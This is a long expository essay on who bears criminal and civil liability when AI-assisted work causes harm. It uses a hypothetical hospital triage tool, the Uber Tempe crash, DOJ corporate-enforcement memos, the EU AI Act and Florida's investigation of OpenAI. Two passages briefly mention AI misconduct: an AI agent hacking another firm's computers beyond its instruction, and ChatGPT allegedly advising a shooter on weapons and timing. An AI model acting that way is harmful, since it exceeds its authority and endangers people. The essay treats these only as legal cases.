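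In the United Kingdom, the wrongdoer's rank matters far more than in the United States. *Corporate Criminal Liability under the Crime and Policing Bill 2025*, written by the barristers' chambers 25 Bedford Row before the bill became law, gives the example of a safety-conscious ferry company whose drunk senior manager presses the wrong button for the bow doors, capsizing the ferry. The company would be guilty of manslaughter along with the manager, but not if a junior manager made the same mistake, even though its safety arrangements would be no different. Parliament passed the relevant clause unchanged, so the criticism still applies.

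According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Bill* (2025), the aim is to fit corporate liability to modern companies, "particularly large complex structures". Section 250 only partly achieves this. Prosecutors no longer have to find an offender at the very top, but they still have to find one among the senior managers. If three managers each made a reasonable decision on incomplete information, none has committed an offence and section 250 does not apply, however dangerous the result. Prosecutors had not brought any cases under the 2023 version by July 2026, so it is unclear how courts will interpret its terms.

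Two older kinds of offence suit organizational accidents better. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, an organization is guilty if a gross breach of its duty of care causes a death and the way its senior management ran its activities was a substantial element in the breach. No individual manager has to be guilty of an offence. Health and safety law goes further. It requires employers to protect the public as far as is reasonably practicable, and an employer can be guilty even if nobody is hurt. Its directors and managers may also be guilty if its offence resulted from their consent, connivance or neglect. Employees have their own duty to take reasonable care. In a 2025 case about a patient's death, which did not involve AI, an English jury acquitted a health service trust of corporate manslaughter and a ward manager of manslaughter, but convicted both of health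 and safety offences.

### Who answers under the EU's AI Act?

The AI Act places its duties on the deployer, which can be a company, a public body or a self-employed professional, but not someone using AI for private purposes. The nurse, who uses the tool under the hospital's authority, is not a deployer.

The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to give overseers training, authority and support. Article 14 also requires the provider to build the system so that overseers can understand its limits, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. Htin complains that laws of this kind require a human to be present without ensuring that the human can do the job. This is only partly fair to the AI Act, which requires authority and support but sets no minimum time for a decision. A regulator would therefore have to argue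 that one minute is too little to count as support.

A deployer that breaks these duties can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower). The deployer pays the fine, not the overseer, but the overseer may still face discipline or a civil claim under national law. Each member state decides how far its authorities may fine public bodies, so a public hospital may pay less than a private one, or nothing.

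None of these duties applies yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include emergency patient triage, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

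### Why most AI failures are not crimes

Most people involved in an AI failure have been careless at worst, and ordinary carelessness is usually a matter for civil courts. English law punishes a negligent killing as manslaughter only if the negligence was gross. Much of the harm that AI causes, such as Moffatt's lost refund, also falls outside criminal law.

An AI agent's conduct alone does not make a company liable under section 250. An agent might break into another company's computers while carrying out an innocent instruction. Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act, a person commits the basic hacking offence only if they intend to gain access and know that it is unauthorized. If nobody knew what the agent was doing, nobody committed an offence that section 250 could attribute to the company. The law firm CMS's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes the company's risk as arising where a senior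 manager "directs or authorises" the intrusion.

The table applies each rule to two versions of the hospital case. In the original, the executive had seen that the tool missed urgent cases. In the other, the staff together knew enough to foresee the death, but no one person did.

| Route to the hospital | The executive saw the danger | Nobody knew enough |
|---|---|---|
| Civil claim | Very likely to succeed | Likely to succeed if the system was unsafe |
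| US rule on employees' crimes | Possible only if the executive's approval was itself a crime | Very unlikely |
| UK section 250 | Possible if the executive was grossly negligent | Not available |
| UK corporate manslaughter | Possible | Possible if senior managers' failure to share information was a gross breach |
| UK health and safety offence | Likely | Likely if better communication was reasonably practicable |
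| EU AI Act fine, once the duties apply | Likely for the one-minute checks, if the hospital is not exempt | The same |

The Tempe crash shows how this can leave the operator as the only defendant. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, which requires recklessness, and prosecutors could try to prove that from one person's conduct on one evening. Uber's failings were decisions about braking, staffing and supervision that different people had made over many months. Many American states, unlike the federal courts, also convict a company of a serious offence only if a senior manager took part in it or tolerated it. Prosecutors gave no reasons for clearing Uber, so it is unclear how much this mattered. Miller's email was probably the best evidence that executives knew of the danger, but it reached them only days before the crash.

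## How do prosecutors choose between people and companies?

After the Tempe crash, Arizona's prosecutors charged the operator and cleared Uber without giving reasons. Federal prosecutors in the United States have published policies for making the same choice. The Department of Justice has rewritten these policies several times since 2015, and much of the debate has been about how much a company must tell prosecutors about its own staff.

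A prosecutor with evidence against a company can take it to trial, accept a guilty plea, or end the case without a conviction in one of three ways. In a declination, the prosecutor brings no charge. In a non-prosecution agreement (NPA), the prosecutor promises not to charge the company if it meets certain conditions, such as paying a fine and improving its controls. In a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), the prosecutor files a charge, suspends it, and drops it if the company keeps its promises. Prosecutors used these agreements much more after 2002, when the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed following its indictment and thousands of innocent employees lost their jobs.

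The Department's manual lists factors prosecutors should weigh before charging a company, including how widespread the wrongdoing was, whether managers took part, the company's record and cooperation, and the harm a conviction would do to innocent people. Prosecutors should also consider whether prosecuting the individuals responsible would be enough. A case against an employee can therefore be a reason not to charge the company.

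The patient's death at the hospital would probably not be a federal crime, so suppose the hospital also billed Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, for four-minute checks that its nurses made in one minute. The manager told a billing clerk to enter four minutes every time. The executive saw that the hospital was billing four hours of checks for every hour its nurses worked, and said nothing. Over two years the hospital gained $20 million. This is ordinary health care fraud, and it is the most likely way for an unsafe AI system to lead federal prosecutors to investigate a hospital.

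### From the Yates memo to the Galeotti memo

In September 2015 Sally Yates, then Deputy Attorney General, issued *Individual Accountability for Corporate Wrongdoing*, known as the Yates memo. Banks had paid billions of dollars over the 2008 financial crisis, but almost none of their executives had gone to prison. Yates described the problem of many hands, though not by that name, and noted that senior executives are often too far from the daily work for prosecutors to prove what they knew.

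To get proof against individuals, Yates required companies that wanted any credit for cooperating to give prosecutors all the relevant facts about every individual involved, whatever their rank. Prosecutors had to investigate individuals from the start. They could not normally let a company's settlement protect its staff, and they needed a plan for the individual cases before settling with the company.

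In November 2018 a later Deputy Attorney General, Rod Rosenstein, narrowed the requirement to people who were "substantially involved" in the misconduct. He argued that investigations were dragging on while companies collected information about employees nobody would ever prosecute. His complaint was fair, but the change let companies judge who was substantially involved. The hospital's lawyers could have named the clerk and the manager but left out an executive who had only read some totals.

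Lisa Monaco, who held the same office under President Biden, removed the word "substantially" in October 2021, so companies again had to identify everyone involved. She also told prosecutors to consider a company's whole record of misconduct and ended any presumption against appointing outside monitors.

Under a second Monaco memo, in September 2022, companies had to hand over evidence about individuals promptly, before it went stale, and prosecutors were to try to finish with individuals before or at the same time as they settled with the company. Monaco also wanted credit for companies that took back bonuses from wrongdoers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy*, the same memo told every part of the Department that prosecutes corporate crime to publish a policy rewarding companies that report themselves. Venable's *DOJ Standardizes Its Corporate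 Criminal Enforcement Framework* (2026) describes the result as a fragmented system with different rules in different offices.

Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Criminal Division, changed the emphasis in a memo on May 12, 2025. He wrote that the Department's "first priority is to prosecute individual criminals" because individuals commit these crimes, often at the expense of shareholders and workers. He added that some corporate misconduct does not warrant federal prosecution, and that civil penalties or cases against individuals may be enough. He also wrote that agreements with companies should generally last no more than three years and that prosecutors should appoint monitors less often.

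Yates and Galeotti both wanted to bring more individuals to court, but for nearly opposite reasons. Yates worried that companies were paying fines while their executives escaped punishment, and Galeotti worried that shareholders and workers were suffering for crimes individuals had committed. Under Yates's approach, the hospital and its executive would both face a penalty, whereas under Galeotti's, charging the executive makes it easier to avoid penalizing the hospital.

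### The 2026 policy, step by step

On March 10, 2026 the Department published its first Corporate Enforcement Policy for all its criminal cases except antitrust. It replaced the separate policies of individual offices, including one that federal prosecutors in Manhattan had issued two weeks earlier. The law firm Paul Weiss sets out four conditions that a company must meet to receive a declination:

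1. **It reports itself.** The hospital has to tell the Department about the billing before investigators are about to find out anyway. Telling only a health regulator generally does not count. If an employee reports the fraud internally, the hospital must go to the Department as soon as is reasonably practicable, and within 120 days at the latest.
2. **It cooperates fully**, which mostly means giving prosecutors evidence, including evidence about its own people.
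3. **It puts things right.** The hospital has to find the root cause of the misconduct, fix it, run an effective compliance programme and discipline those responsible.
4. **There are no aggravating circumstances**, such as unusually serious harm, fraud throughout the organization, or a criminal case or settlement in the past five years. An older case also counts if the misconduct was similar.

The policy's rule on older cases bears most directly on repeat failures. A hospital that settled over false billing in 2016 could not expect a guarantee that prosecutors would decline to charge it for false billing in 2026. They may still decline after weighing the aggravating circumstances against the company's cooperation and its efforts to fix the problem.

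The third condition requires both a change in working conditions and the discipline of staff, remedies that this debate treats as alternatives. The Department's definition of discipline also covers people who failed to supervise, so the hospital could not meet the condition by dismissing only the clerk. Since September 2024, the Criminal Division's guidance for prosecutors on compliance programmes has included questions about how a company governs its use of AI, including who is accountable for it and how people check its decisions. The hospital would have trouble answering the last question well if it allowed staff only one minute per patient.

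To cooperate fully, a company must disclose all the facts it knows about the officers, employees and agents involved in the crime, though it need not give up confidential communications with its lawyers. The law firm Robins Kaplan says the Department wants names, facts and proof rather than abstract claims of corporate fault. The National Law Review lists rolling updates, evidence held overseas and "source attribution" among the demands. Source attribution means telling prosecutors which witness or document each fact came from. The hospital would have to report that the clerk said, in an interview on a certain date, that the manager had given the order, not just that "billing errors occurred in triage".

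Companies that just fail to qualify get the next best outcome. They either reported themselves in good faith but too late, or had aggravating circumstances serious enough to warrant a criminal settlement. If such a company has cooperated and put things right, prosecutors will offer an NPA of less than three years with no monitor, unless the circumstances are particularly bad. They will also cut the fine by 50% to 75% from the bottom of the range in the federal Sentencing Guidelines. The cut was a flat 75% in the Criminal Division's 2025 version, so prosecutors now have some room to reward better cooperation.

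In every other case, prosecutors have discretion over the type of settlement, its length and the fine. The 2025 version limited the discount in these cases to 50%, and A&O Shearman's *US DOJ releases new uniform corporate enforcement policy* found that the 2026 version kept the earlier guidance on such cases.

### What the hospital would pay

Under the Sentencing Guidelines, a company's fine starts from a base amount at least as large as its gain from the crime. The court multiplies this amount by two numbers that depend on how culpable the company was to get the bottom and top of the fine range. For a company of middling culpability, the multipliers are 1 and 2. The hospital gained $20 million, so its range would be $20 million to $40 million.

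When the U.S. Department of Justice declines to prosecute a company, it makes the company give up its gains and compensate victims, and the table assumes that the hospital repays the $20 million however its case ends.

| Outcome | Fine | Fine plus repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Declination | None | $20 million |
| NPA after a late report | $5–10 million | $25–30 million |
| Other settlement with the largest discount | $10 million | $30 million |
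| No discount | $20–40 million | $40–60 million |

On these figures, reporting costs the hospital a certain $20 million, while keeping quiet costs nothing if nobody finds out and $30–60 million if somebody does. If the hospital expected to pay $60 million on discovery, reporting would save it money on average only if it thought the chance of discovery was above one in three. If it expected to pay $30 million, the chance would have to be above two in three.

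The hospital has other reasons to report the fraud. A conviction for defrauding Medicare would exclude the hospital from the programme, which could force it to close, and an employee who knows about the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. The policy therefore depends heavily on staff who are willing to speak up. Compliance Week's *Whistleblower program coming to DOJ's fraud division, McDonald says in memo* (2026) reports that the Department's new fraud division plans its own whistleblower programme.

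The clerk and the manager can't use any of the options in the table. They can negotiate plea deals, but by then the hospital may already have given prosecutors the evidence against them.

### Whom does a company hand over?

The U.S. Department of Justice's corporate enforcement policy rewards companies for coming forward "so that we may hold accountable the individual wrongdoers", as Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche explains in *Department of Justice Releases First-Ever Corporate Enforcement Policy for All Criminal Cases*. This can work well because a company can search its own emails and interview its own staff far faster than prosecutors can. For example, Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Sets Priorities for New National Fraud Enforcement Division* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Department declined to prosecute Campus Eye Management, which had reported alleged health care fraud and kickbacks,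 cooperated and agreed to compensate victims. Prosecutors charged one of its executives separately.

However, the company investigates itself, through lawyers it pays. If the hospital's executive hires the lawyers, they will find the clerk's login on every false claim and the manager's instruction in an email. The executive only read a report and did nothing, which leaves almost no evidence. A company that conceals a senior culprit risks losing its credit for cooperating, but only if prosecutors notice, and they rely on the company because they cannot do all the work themselves.

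*The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015), by the law professor Brandon Garrett, has the best-known data on this. It covers the deferred and non-prosecution agreements that federal prosecutors made with companies between 2001 and 2014. Prosecutors charged individuals in only about a third of these cases, 414 people in all. About 30% of them (126 people) were presidents (13), chief executives (26), chief financial officers (28) or vice presidents (59). Most of the rest were middle managers.

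Critics can point out that in two thirds of the settlements, the company paid but no individual was charged. The figures on rank are harder to interpret. Senior executives make up far less than 30% of most companies' staff, so prosecutors charged them disproportionately often, but executives also have more power to start or stop a fraud. Garrett's data do not distinguish companies that shielded their leaders from companies whose leaders did not know about the fraud. The data also end before the Yates memo, so they cannot show whether it helped.

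The prosecution of Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot, fits the suspicion of scapegoating better than most. Two crashes of the 737 MAX had killed 346 people after automated flight-control software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. In a 2021 deferred prosecution agreement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived regulators about this software, and prosecutors accepted that senior management had not been behind the deception. They then charged only Forkner, whose lawyers called him a scapegoat. A jury acquitted him in 2022. The acquittal does not prove that anyone more senior was guilty, but Forkner had not designed the software or decided to sell the aircraft with it.

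Pressure on companies to cooperate can also be unfair to employees who did break the law, and some of them may escape punishment because their employer went too far in helping prosecutors. In 2005 the accounting firm KPMG made a deferred prosecution agreement over illegal tax shelters. In 2007 a federal judge dismissed the charges against 13 of its former partners and staff because prosecutors had pressed the firm to stop paying the legal fees of employees who would not cooperate. An appeals court agreed, and the Department now forbids prosecutors to consider such payments when judging whether a company has cooperated. In a later case, over the rigging of interest rates at Deutsche Bank, another judge found that the government had in effect outsourced its investigation to the bank's lawyers, who had interviewed a trader under threat of dismissal.

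The policy could reduce the risk of scapegoating if prosecutors asked how the company chose whom to name. They could require uninvolved board members to hire the lawyers, and ask who supervised each person on the list and what that supervisor saw. The rule on source attribution also helps, because a prosecutor who knows that every fact about the clerk came from the manager will know whom to interview next.

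### Cases in 2025 and 2026

Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Criminal Law and Corporate Enforcement Developments in 2025* (2026) counted 74 negotiated settlements with companies in 2025, down from 99 in 2024.

By contrast, the Criminal Division's Fraud Section, which handled many of the largest cases, brought 15 corporate enforcement actions in 2025, more than in 2024, according to the lawyer Sean Tonolli. Twelve were settlements, none of which came with a monitor. The other three were indictments, the section's first indictments of companies in 15 years. They charged Smartmatic, which makes voting machines, Done Global, which arranged prescriptions online, and a business connected with Done. Prosecutors had already charged senior executives of Smartmatic and Done, so in these cases they put individuals first but still charged the company.

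Wainstein's *DOJ Highlights 2025 Fraud Enforcement Activity* reports that in the same year the section charged more than 250 individuals. That is about 17 people for every company. The ratio exaggerates the preference for individuals, because many health care fraud defendants are doctors or clinic owners with no large employer to charge. It also isn't comparable with Garrett's figures, which cover company settlements and track whether anyone else was charged. Individual cases continued at that pace in 2026, when a single health care operation in June led to charges against 455 defendants.

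Barbara McQuade, a former federal prosecutor, argues in *The 'war on fraud' is targeting the wrong crimes* (2026) that the Justice Department is spending dwindling resources on the wrong people and cases, citing corporate cases that it dropped after investigating and charging them. Department officials deny going easy on business and say the policies are "not shields for criminal conduct", according to Holland & Knight's *DOJ Leaders Affirm New Approach to Corporate Criminal Enforcement*.

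Colin McDonald, who heads the National Fraud Enforcement Division that President Trump created in 2026, blames companies more directly than Galeotti did. In an August memo, *The Fraud Division's Enforcement Priorities* (2026), he wrote that businesses frequently commit fraud and are eager to profit from their employees' crimes. He also reported a "strong pipeline" of corporate cases and expected the division to have about 500 lawyers and staff by late August.

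The critics are right so far about the number of settlements. But we would also expect fewer settlements if more companies reported themselves and received declinations, and a single year of data is weak evidence when investigations often last several years. Neither side's figures show whether the people prosecutors charged had any control over the conditions that led to the crime, which matters most for preventing a repeat.

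On October 1, 2026, McDonald's division released a memo on how it will decide whether to charge companies. According to Law360's *DOJ Outlines New Corporate Fraud Enforcement Priorities*, prosecutors "must place great weight" on a new list of factors, including whether a case involves government programmes, threats to national security or immigration offences. MLex's *New US DOJ Fraud Division gets marching orders for corporate investigations* reports that prosecutors should otherwise follow the Department-wide policies, and quotes the law firm Mayer Brown calling the memo the Department's "most detailed explanation to date" of the division's approach. Compliance Week reports plans for a section that will check whether companies keep to their settlements. The section could do some of the work of the monitors whom prosecutors have stopped appointing.

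Oddly, the hospital would be near the top of the list's priorities for cheating Medicare over the length of the checks, but not for the short checks themselves. The Fraud Section's Health and Safety Unit, which was set up in 2025 with more than 20 prosecutors according to JD Supra's *DOJ Fraud Section 2025 Year-in-Review*, might take more interest in safety. The organization chart attached to McDonald's August memo shows no section of that name, though the unit may be part of another section.

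### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

Prosecutors can demand a company's records if they do not want to rely on its own account. On April 21, 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI, which built ChatGPT and runs it for the public. State prosecutors had read ChatGPT's conversations with Phoenix Ikner, whom Florida had charged with killing two people and injuring six at Florida State University a year earlier. Uthmeier alleges that ChatGPT gave Ikner advice on weapons, timing and location, according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026).

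The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) lists what prosecutors subpoenaed from OpenAI. They demanded its policies and training materials on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, and on reporting crimes to the police, with the date of every change. They also demanded an organizational chart of its executives, directors, department heads and senior managers, and a list of all employees working on ChatGPT with their titles or roles. OpenAI had to supply both for March 1, 2024, October 1, 2024 and April 17, 2025, the day of the shooting. Prosecutors could then match each version of a policy to the people in charge at the time.

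Using an organization chart keeps the company from choosing the names, but the chart shows only formal roles, not who knew what or who could have changed anything. Djabi and Sitte de Longueval's review suggests that formal roles make scapegoating easier. An employee with "safety" in their job title could attract suspicion for a decision that someone else made over their objections.

The legal theory is also difficult. In Florida, anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as responsible as the person who commits it. Uthmeier said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder", but it is not, so prosecutors would need to show that OpenAI or one of its employees was the accomplice. An accomplice normally has to intend that the crime take place. It is hard to imagine that any employee intended this shooting or even knew Ikner was planning it. As with section 250 in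 Britain, the rule may not apply because no individual is guilty.

Uthmeier has since tried other approaches. On June 1, Florida filed a ten-count civil suit under consumer protection law that seeks to hold OpenAI liable, along with its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally (Tech Times, *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). In September, Uthmeier called for a new law with criminal penalties for corporations whose chatbots engage in criminal activity (Perry, *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*, 2026). That request suggests some doubt about whether existing law is enough, although the investigation was still under way when Rohrer covered the proposal in *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida* (2026). Later that month, Uthmeier asked the court in the civil case to stop OpenAI's development work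 (Rohrer, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, 2026).

By early December 2026, Florida had announced no criminal charges against OpenAI or its staff. The state's claim against Altman is civil, so it does not require proof of a crime.

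## In theory, whose penalty prevents more harm?

Prosecutors' policies set out whom to charge without estimating how each choice would affect later decisions about staffing or supervision. Economists have tried to estimate this by setting guilt aside and treating a penalty as a price. They assume that people and organizations take a precaution when it costs them less than the penalties it is likely to avoid. On this view, a good penalty leads them to take every precaution that is worth its cost to society, and no others.

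Suppose that a death at the hospital does $2,000,000 of harm, and that four-minute checks cost $200,000 a year more than one-minute checks. Both figures are lower than in the negligence example, so a badly aimed penalty is less likely to work by luck. The longer checks cut the yearly risk of a fatal miss from 20% to 5%. That prevents an average of $300,000 of harm a year (15% of $2,000,000), so they are worth the extra $200,000.

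### When it makes no difference who pays

If a regulator fines the hospital $2,000,000 for every fatal miss, the hospital can expect to pay $400,000 a year at the fast pace and $100,000 at the slow one. The slower checks cost $200,000 and save $300,000 in expected fines, so the hospital pays for them.

Suppose the regulator fines the nurse instead, and the nurse is rich enough to pay. A nurse would need about $400,000 a year in extra pay to accept the risk of one-minute checks, but only $100,000 for four-minute checks. The hospital can cut its wage bill by $300,000 if it spends $200,000 on slower checks, so it buys them, as before. If several nurses share the risk, their extra pay adds up to the same amount.

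Economists' equivalence principle is that only the total penalty matters, not who pays it, because wages and contracts pass the cost to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. An encyclopedia entry on FindLaw credits Lewis Kornhauser (1982) and Alan Sykes (1984) with a version for vicarious liability, in which holding an employer liable for an employee's wrongs has little effect on efficiency if both could pay and can bargain cheaply.

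These conditions are hard to meet. Both sides must also know the risk, and every death must lead to a penalty. Nurses are unlikely to know that a faster pace has quadrupled the chance of a fatal miss, and an employer would not hire one who asked for another $400,000 to work at that pace.

### Employees who cannot pay

Most nurses do not have $2,000,000. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses people who owe more than they have, which makes them judgment-proof. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000, because that is the most they can lose.

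If the nurse has only $50,000, the expected penalty is $10,000 a year at one minute per check and $2,500 at four. Even if the nurse could pass the whole penalty on to the hospital through higher wages, slower checks would save the hospital only $7,500 and cost it $200,000. Raising the official fine to $20 million would change nothing, because the nurse still couldn't pay more than $50,000.

On these figures, a fine leads to slower checks only if the payer can lose more than about $1.33 million, since 15% of that is $200,000. Some employers also have too little to lose. A small clinic with $500,000 in assets would not slow down, because doing so would save it only $75,000 a year in expected fines. Shavell's example is an electricity company whose $100 million in assets would not cover the billions in losses its nuclear plant could cause.

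Shavell shows that a negligence rule reduces the problem. If the clinic has to pay only when it was careless, slower checks remove its whole expected penalty instead of three quarters of it. A clinic with $1 million in assets would then find the slower pace worthwhile, though the clinic with $500,000 would still choose the faster one.

Insurance could help, but the clinic has little reason to buy it, because three quarters of the premium for $2,000,000 of cover would pay for losses that the clinic could never bear itself. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) therefore considers making insurance or a minimum level of assets a condition of carrying on a dangerous activity. An insurer that could verify the pace of checks would charge the clinic about $400,000 a year for fast checks and $100,000 for slow ones, which would restore the clinic's incentive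 to be careful. An insurer that could not verify the pace would charge the same either way, and the clinic would have less reason to be careful than it had without insurance. Such requirements can also shut out poorer organizations whose work is worth the risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies the same reasoning to companies that build the most advanced AI models, and argues that insurance has to be compulsory because a judgment-proof company gains nothing from covering losses it would never pay.

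### What an employer cannot do to its staff

Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, make the strongest economic case for punishing individuals by looking at care that only the employee can take. For example, a hospital can pay for the time a nurse needs to read a patient's record, but only the nurse can do the reading.

In one example, an accident would cause $500,000 of harm. An employee can cut its probability from 4% to 1% by taking care, at a personal cost equivalent to $2,000. The employer pays for every accident, so it wants the employee to be careful, but its harshest penalty is withholding the year's pay of about $32,000. Taking care lowers the chance of losing that pay by three percentage points, which is worth only about $970 to the employee, so the employee doesn't do it. If the state can take another $100,000, taking care is worth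 about $4,000 and the employee does it. The state can often collect more than an employer can, because people who risk jail for an unpaid fine will borrow from friends and relatives to pay it.

The employer is better off as well. It pays higher wages to compensate employees for the risk of a fine, but it saves more in damages, so its total costs fall by about a quarter. Polinsky and Shavell recommend subtracting the employee's fine from the employer's liability, which leaves the employer owing $400,000. Otherwise the employer pays that part twice, once in damages and once in wages. This reduction is much smaller than letting a company off entirely because prosecutors have charged one of its staff.

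Their argument fits the Tempe crash better than it fits the hospital. Watching the road would have taken Rafaela Vasquez almost no effort, while Uber's harshest sanction was dismissal and its managers rarely checked the videos. An employer's sanctions deter even less when nobody can tell which member of a team was at fault, because employees may then expect to escape them.

The nurse cannot make a one-minute check safe by trying harder. Polinsky and Shavell would punish employees only for negligence, so a nurse who did the job properly would owe nothing. They warn that if courts misjudge negligence, staff will become too cautious or avoid useful work. A nurse who expected blame for every miss might send every patient to urgent care, which would make the tool pointless.

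Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) treat prison as a second-best option when an employee's limited assets, or legal limits on fines, make fines too weak a deterrent. Under a negligence rule, the threat of prison may be enough without anyone being imprisoned, but it only works on people who can meet the standard of care.

### Deaths that nobody traces to the tool

So far the example has assumed that every fatal miss leads to a fine, but if a patient dies at home a week later, there may be little evidence linking the death to the triage tool. If half of these deaths are linked to it, a $2,000,000 fine costs the hospital an average of $200,000 a year at the fast pace and $50,000 at the slow one. Slower checks would then save $150,000 a year in fines but still cost $200,000, so the hospital keeps the fast pace and pays the occasional fine.

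The remedy is to set the fine at the harm divided by the probability that the hospital has to pay. If that probability is one half, the fine must double to $4,000,000. The table adds the hospital's expected yearly fines or extra wages to the cost of the slower checks.

| Penalty for a death | Hospital's yearly cost, one-minute checks | Hospital's yearly cost, four-minute checks | Slower checks? |
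|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $200,000 | No |
| $2 million on the hospital, every time | $400,000 | $300,000 | Yes |
| $2 million on a nurse who can pay, every time | $400,000 | $300,000 | Yes |
| $2 million on a nurse who has $50,000, every time | $10,000 | $202,500 | No |
| $2 million on the hospital, half the time | $200,000 | $250,000 | No |
| $4 million on the hospital, half the time | $400,000 | $300,000 | Yes |

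A fine can be too large. If every death were discovered, a $4 million fine would make the hospital willing to spend up to $600,000 a year to prevent $300,000 of harm. Polinsky and Shavell point out that excessive liability also raises prices, so customers buy too little of what the firm provides. But if only one death in twenty were discovered, the fine would have to be $40 million, and many hospitals could not pay it.

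The simple multiplier also assumes that the hospital's behavior doesn't affect its chance of being caught. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal study of penalties for failures of human oversight, credits this qualification to Craswell (1999). The assumption fails here because hurried nurses write fewer notes, which makes deaths harder to trace. Suppose investigators trace 30% of the deaths at the fast pace and 70% at the slow one. A $4,000,000 fine then costs the hospital, on average, $240,000 a year if it rushes and $140,000 if it does not. Slowing down saves only $100,000 a year in fines, so the hospital keeps rushing, even though the fine is twice the harm.

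### Why a hospital might prefer not to look

The hospital could trace most of the deaths itself by comparing the tool's recommendations with what later happened to its patients. Suppose this raises the detection rate from 50% to 90% but prevents no accidents on its own. With a $2,000,000 fine and one-minute checks, the hospital's expected fines would rise from $200,000 to $360,000 a year, and it would also have to pay for the comparison, so a hospital that cared only about money would not do it.

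The law professor Jennifer Arlen gave this problem its name in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). When a company is liable for everything its staff do wrong, monitoring them lowers its expected penalties by deterring some wrongdoing but raises them by exposing more of the rest. If the second effect is larger, the company is better off not monitoring.

*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) shows with a small example that a bigger fine cannot remove a company's incentive to avoid monitoring its employees. Without monitoring, five employees break the law and the authorities catch one in five, so the company expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three break the law but the authorities catch half, so it expects to pay one and a half. A bigger fine increases the extra amount the company expects to pay if it monitors.

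The same thing can happen at the hospital even if looking saves lives. Suppose the comparison reveals which symptoms the tool handles badly, and the nurses' extra care with those patients cuts the yearly risk from 20% to 12%. That prevents $160,000 of harm a year, but expected fines still rise from $200,000 to $216,000. They would fall only if the risk dropped below about 11%.

Arlen and Kraakman therefore separate two kinds of effort. Strict liability, which applies whether or not the company was careless, works well for measures that only make harm less likely, such as slower checks. The company knows its own operations better than a court does, so the state can set the penalty and let the company choose its precautions. Strict liability works badly for monitoring, investigating and reporting, because these also make the company more likely to be punished.

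They recommend a two-level penalty: a high fine for companies that do not monitor and report, and a lower one for those that do. The lower fine equals the harm divided by the probability of detection when the company monitors properly, which for the hospital is $2,000,000 divided by 0.9, or about $2.2 million. The higher fine has to be large enough that the hospital prefers to look, and also prefers to confess once it has found something. A fine of $5 million would do both:

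- **Before any death**, a hospital with one-minute checks that looks and reports expects to pay about $400,000 a year. One that does not look expects to pay $500,000.
- **After it finds a death**, reporting costs $2.2 million. Silence costs an average of $2.5 million, if outsiders would still discover half of these deaths.

The lower fine must not be zero, because a hospital that owed nothing once it had reported would have no financial reason to slow the checks. American policy is more lenient and can waive the fine entirely for a company that reports itself, though the company must still compensate victims. *Deterring Corporate Crime* (2022) argues that countries should not exempt companies merely for having a compliance programme that looks effective.

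The two-level penalty also makes a company's threats to report its own staff more believable. Under plain strict liability, a company gains nothing by reporting a wrong that has already happened, and employees who realize this may ignore its threats. Under the two-level penalty, the company pays more if it stays silent, so employees have reason to believe it will report them.

This scheme's weakness is that someone has to judge whether the monitoring was good enough. Arlen and Kraakman wrote mainly about deliberate wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, where a court can check whether a brokerage recorded its calls. A regulator could check fairly easily whether the hospital compared recommendations with outcomes, but could less easily check whether anyone thought carefully about the results. A simpler alternative would bar the authorities from using a company's own findings against it, but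 Arlen and Kraakman doubt that any company would hand over evidence of its staff's crimes and trust prosecutors to disregard it.

Penalties that threaten to destroy a company can lead to more harm. Hamdani and Klement argue that such penalties might discourage monitoring within professional firms, and suggest that civil fines may deter better under some conditions.

### When the people who pay do not decide

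The hospital in these calculations behaves like a single person who sets the pace and pays the fine. In a real hospital, a manager sets the pace, and shareholders or taxpayers pay the fine. A manager who earns a $10,000 bonus each year for keeping staff costs down would lose it by slowing the checks, however much the slower checks would save the hospital.

Personal penalties could work here because the sums involved are much smaller. Suppose the manager expects to be dismissed after a fatal miss, and losing the job would cost $100,000. Slower checks cut that risk by 15 percentage points, which is worth $15,000 a year to the manager, more than the bonus. The penalty could therefore change the manager's decision, even if the manager is no richer than the nurse. It would be useless against the nurse, who cannot change the pace. But if only half the deaths come to light, slower checks are worth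 $7,500 a year to the manager, less than the bonus.

Managers may also profit from misconduct that harms their company because, as Arlen and Kraakman note, they expect to have retired or changed jobs before anyone discovers it. A manager who plans to leave in two years has little to fear from a lawsuit that will take three. The hospital's board could delay bonuses for years and cancel them after a death, but Arlen and Kraakman expect this to be difficult where staff turnover is high. Buell (2017) observes in *Criminally Bad Management* that civil liability and pay arrangements have limited effects on managers, which is one reason people turn to criminal law.

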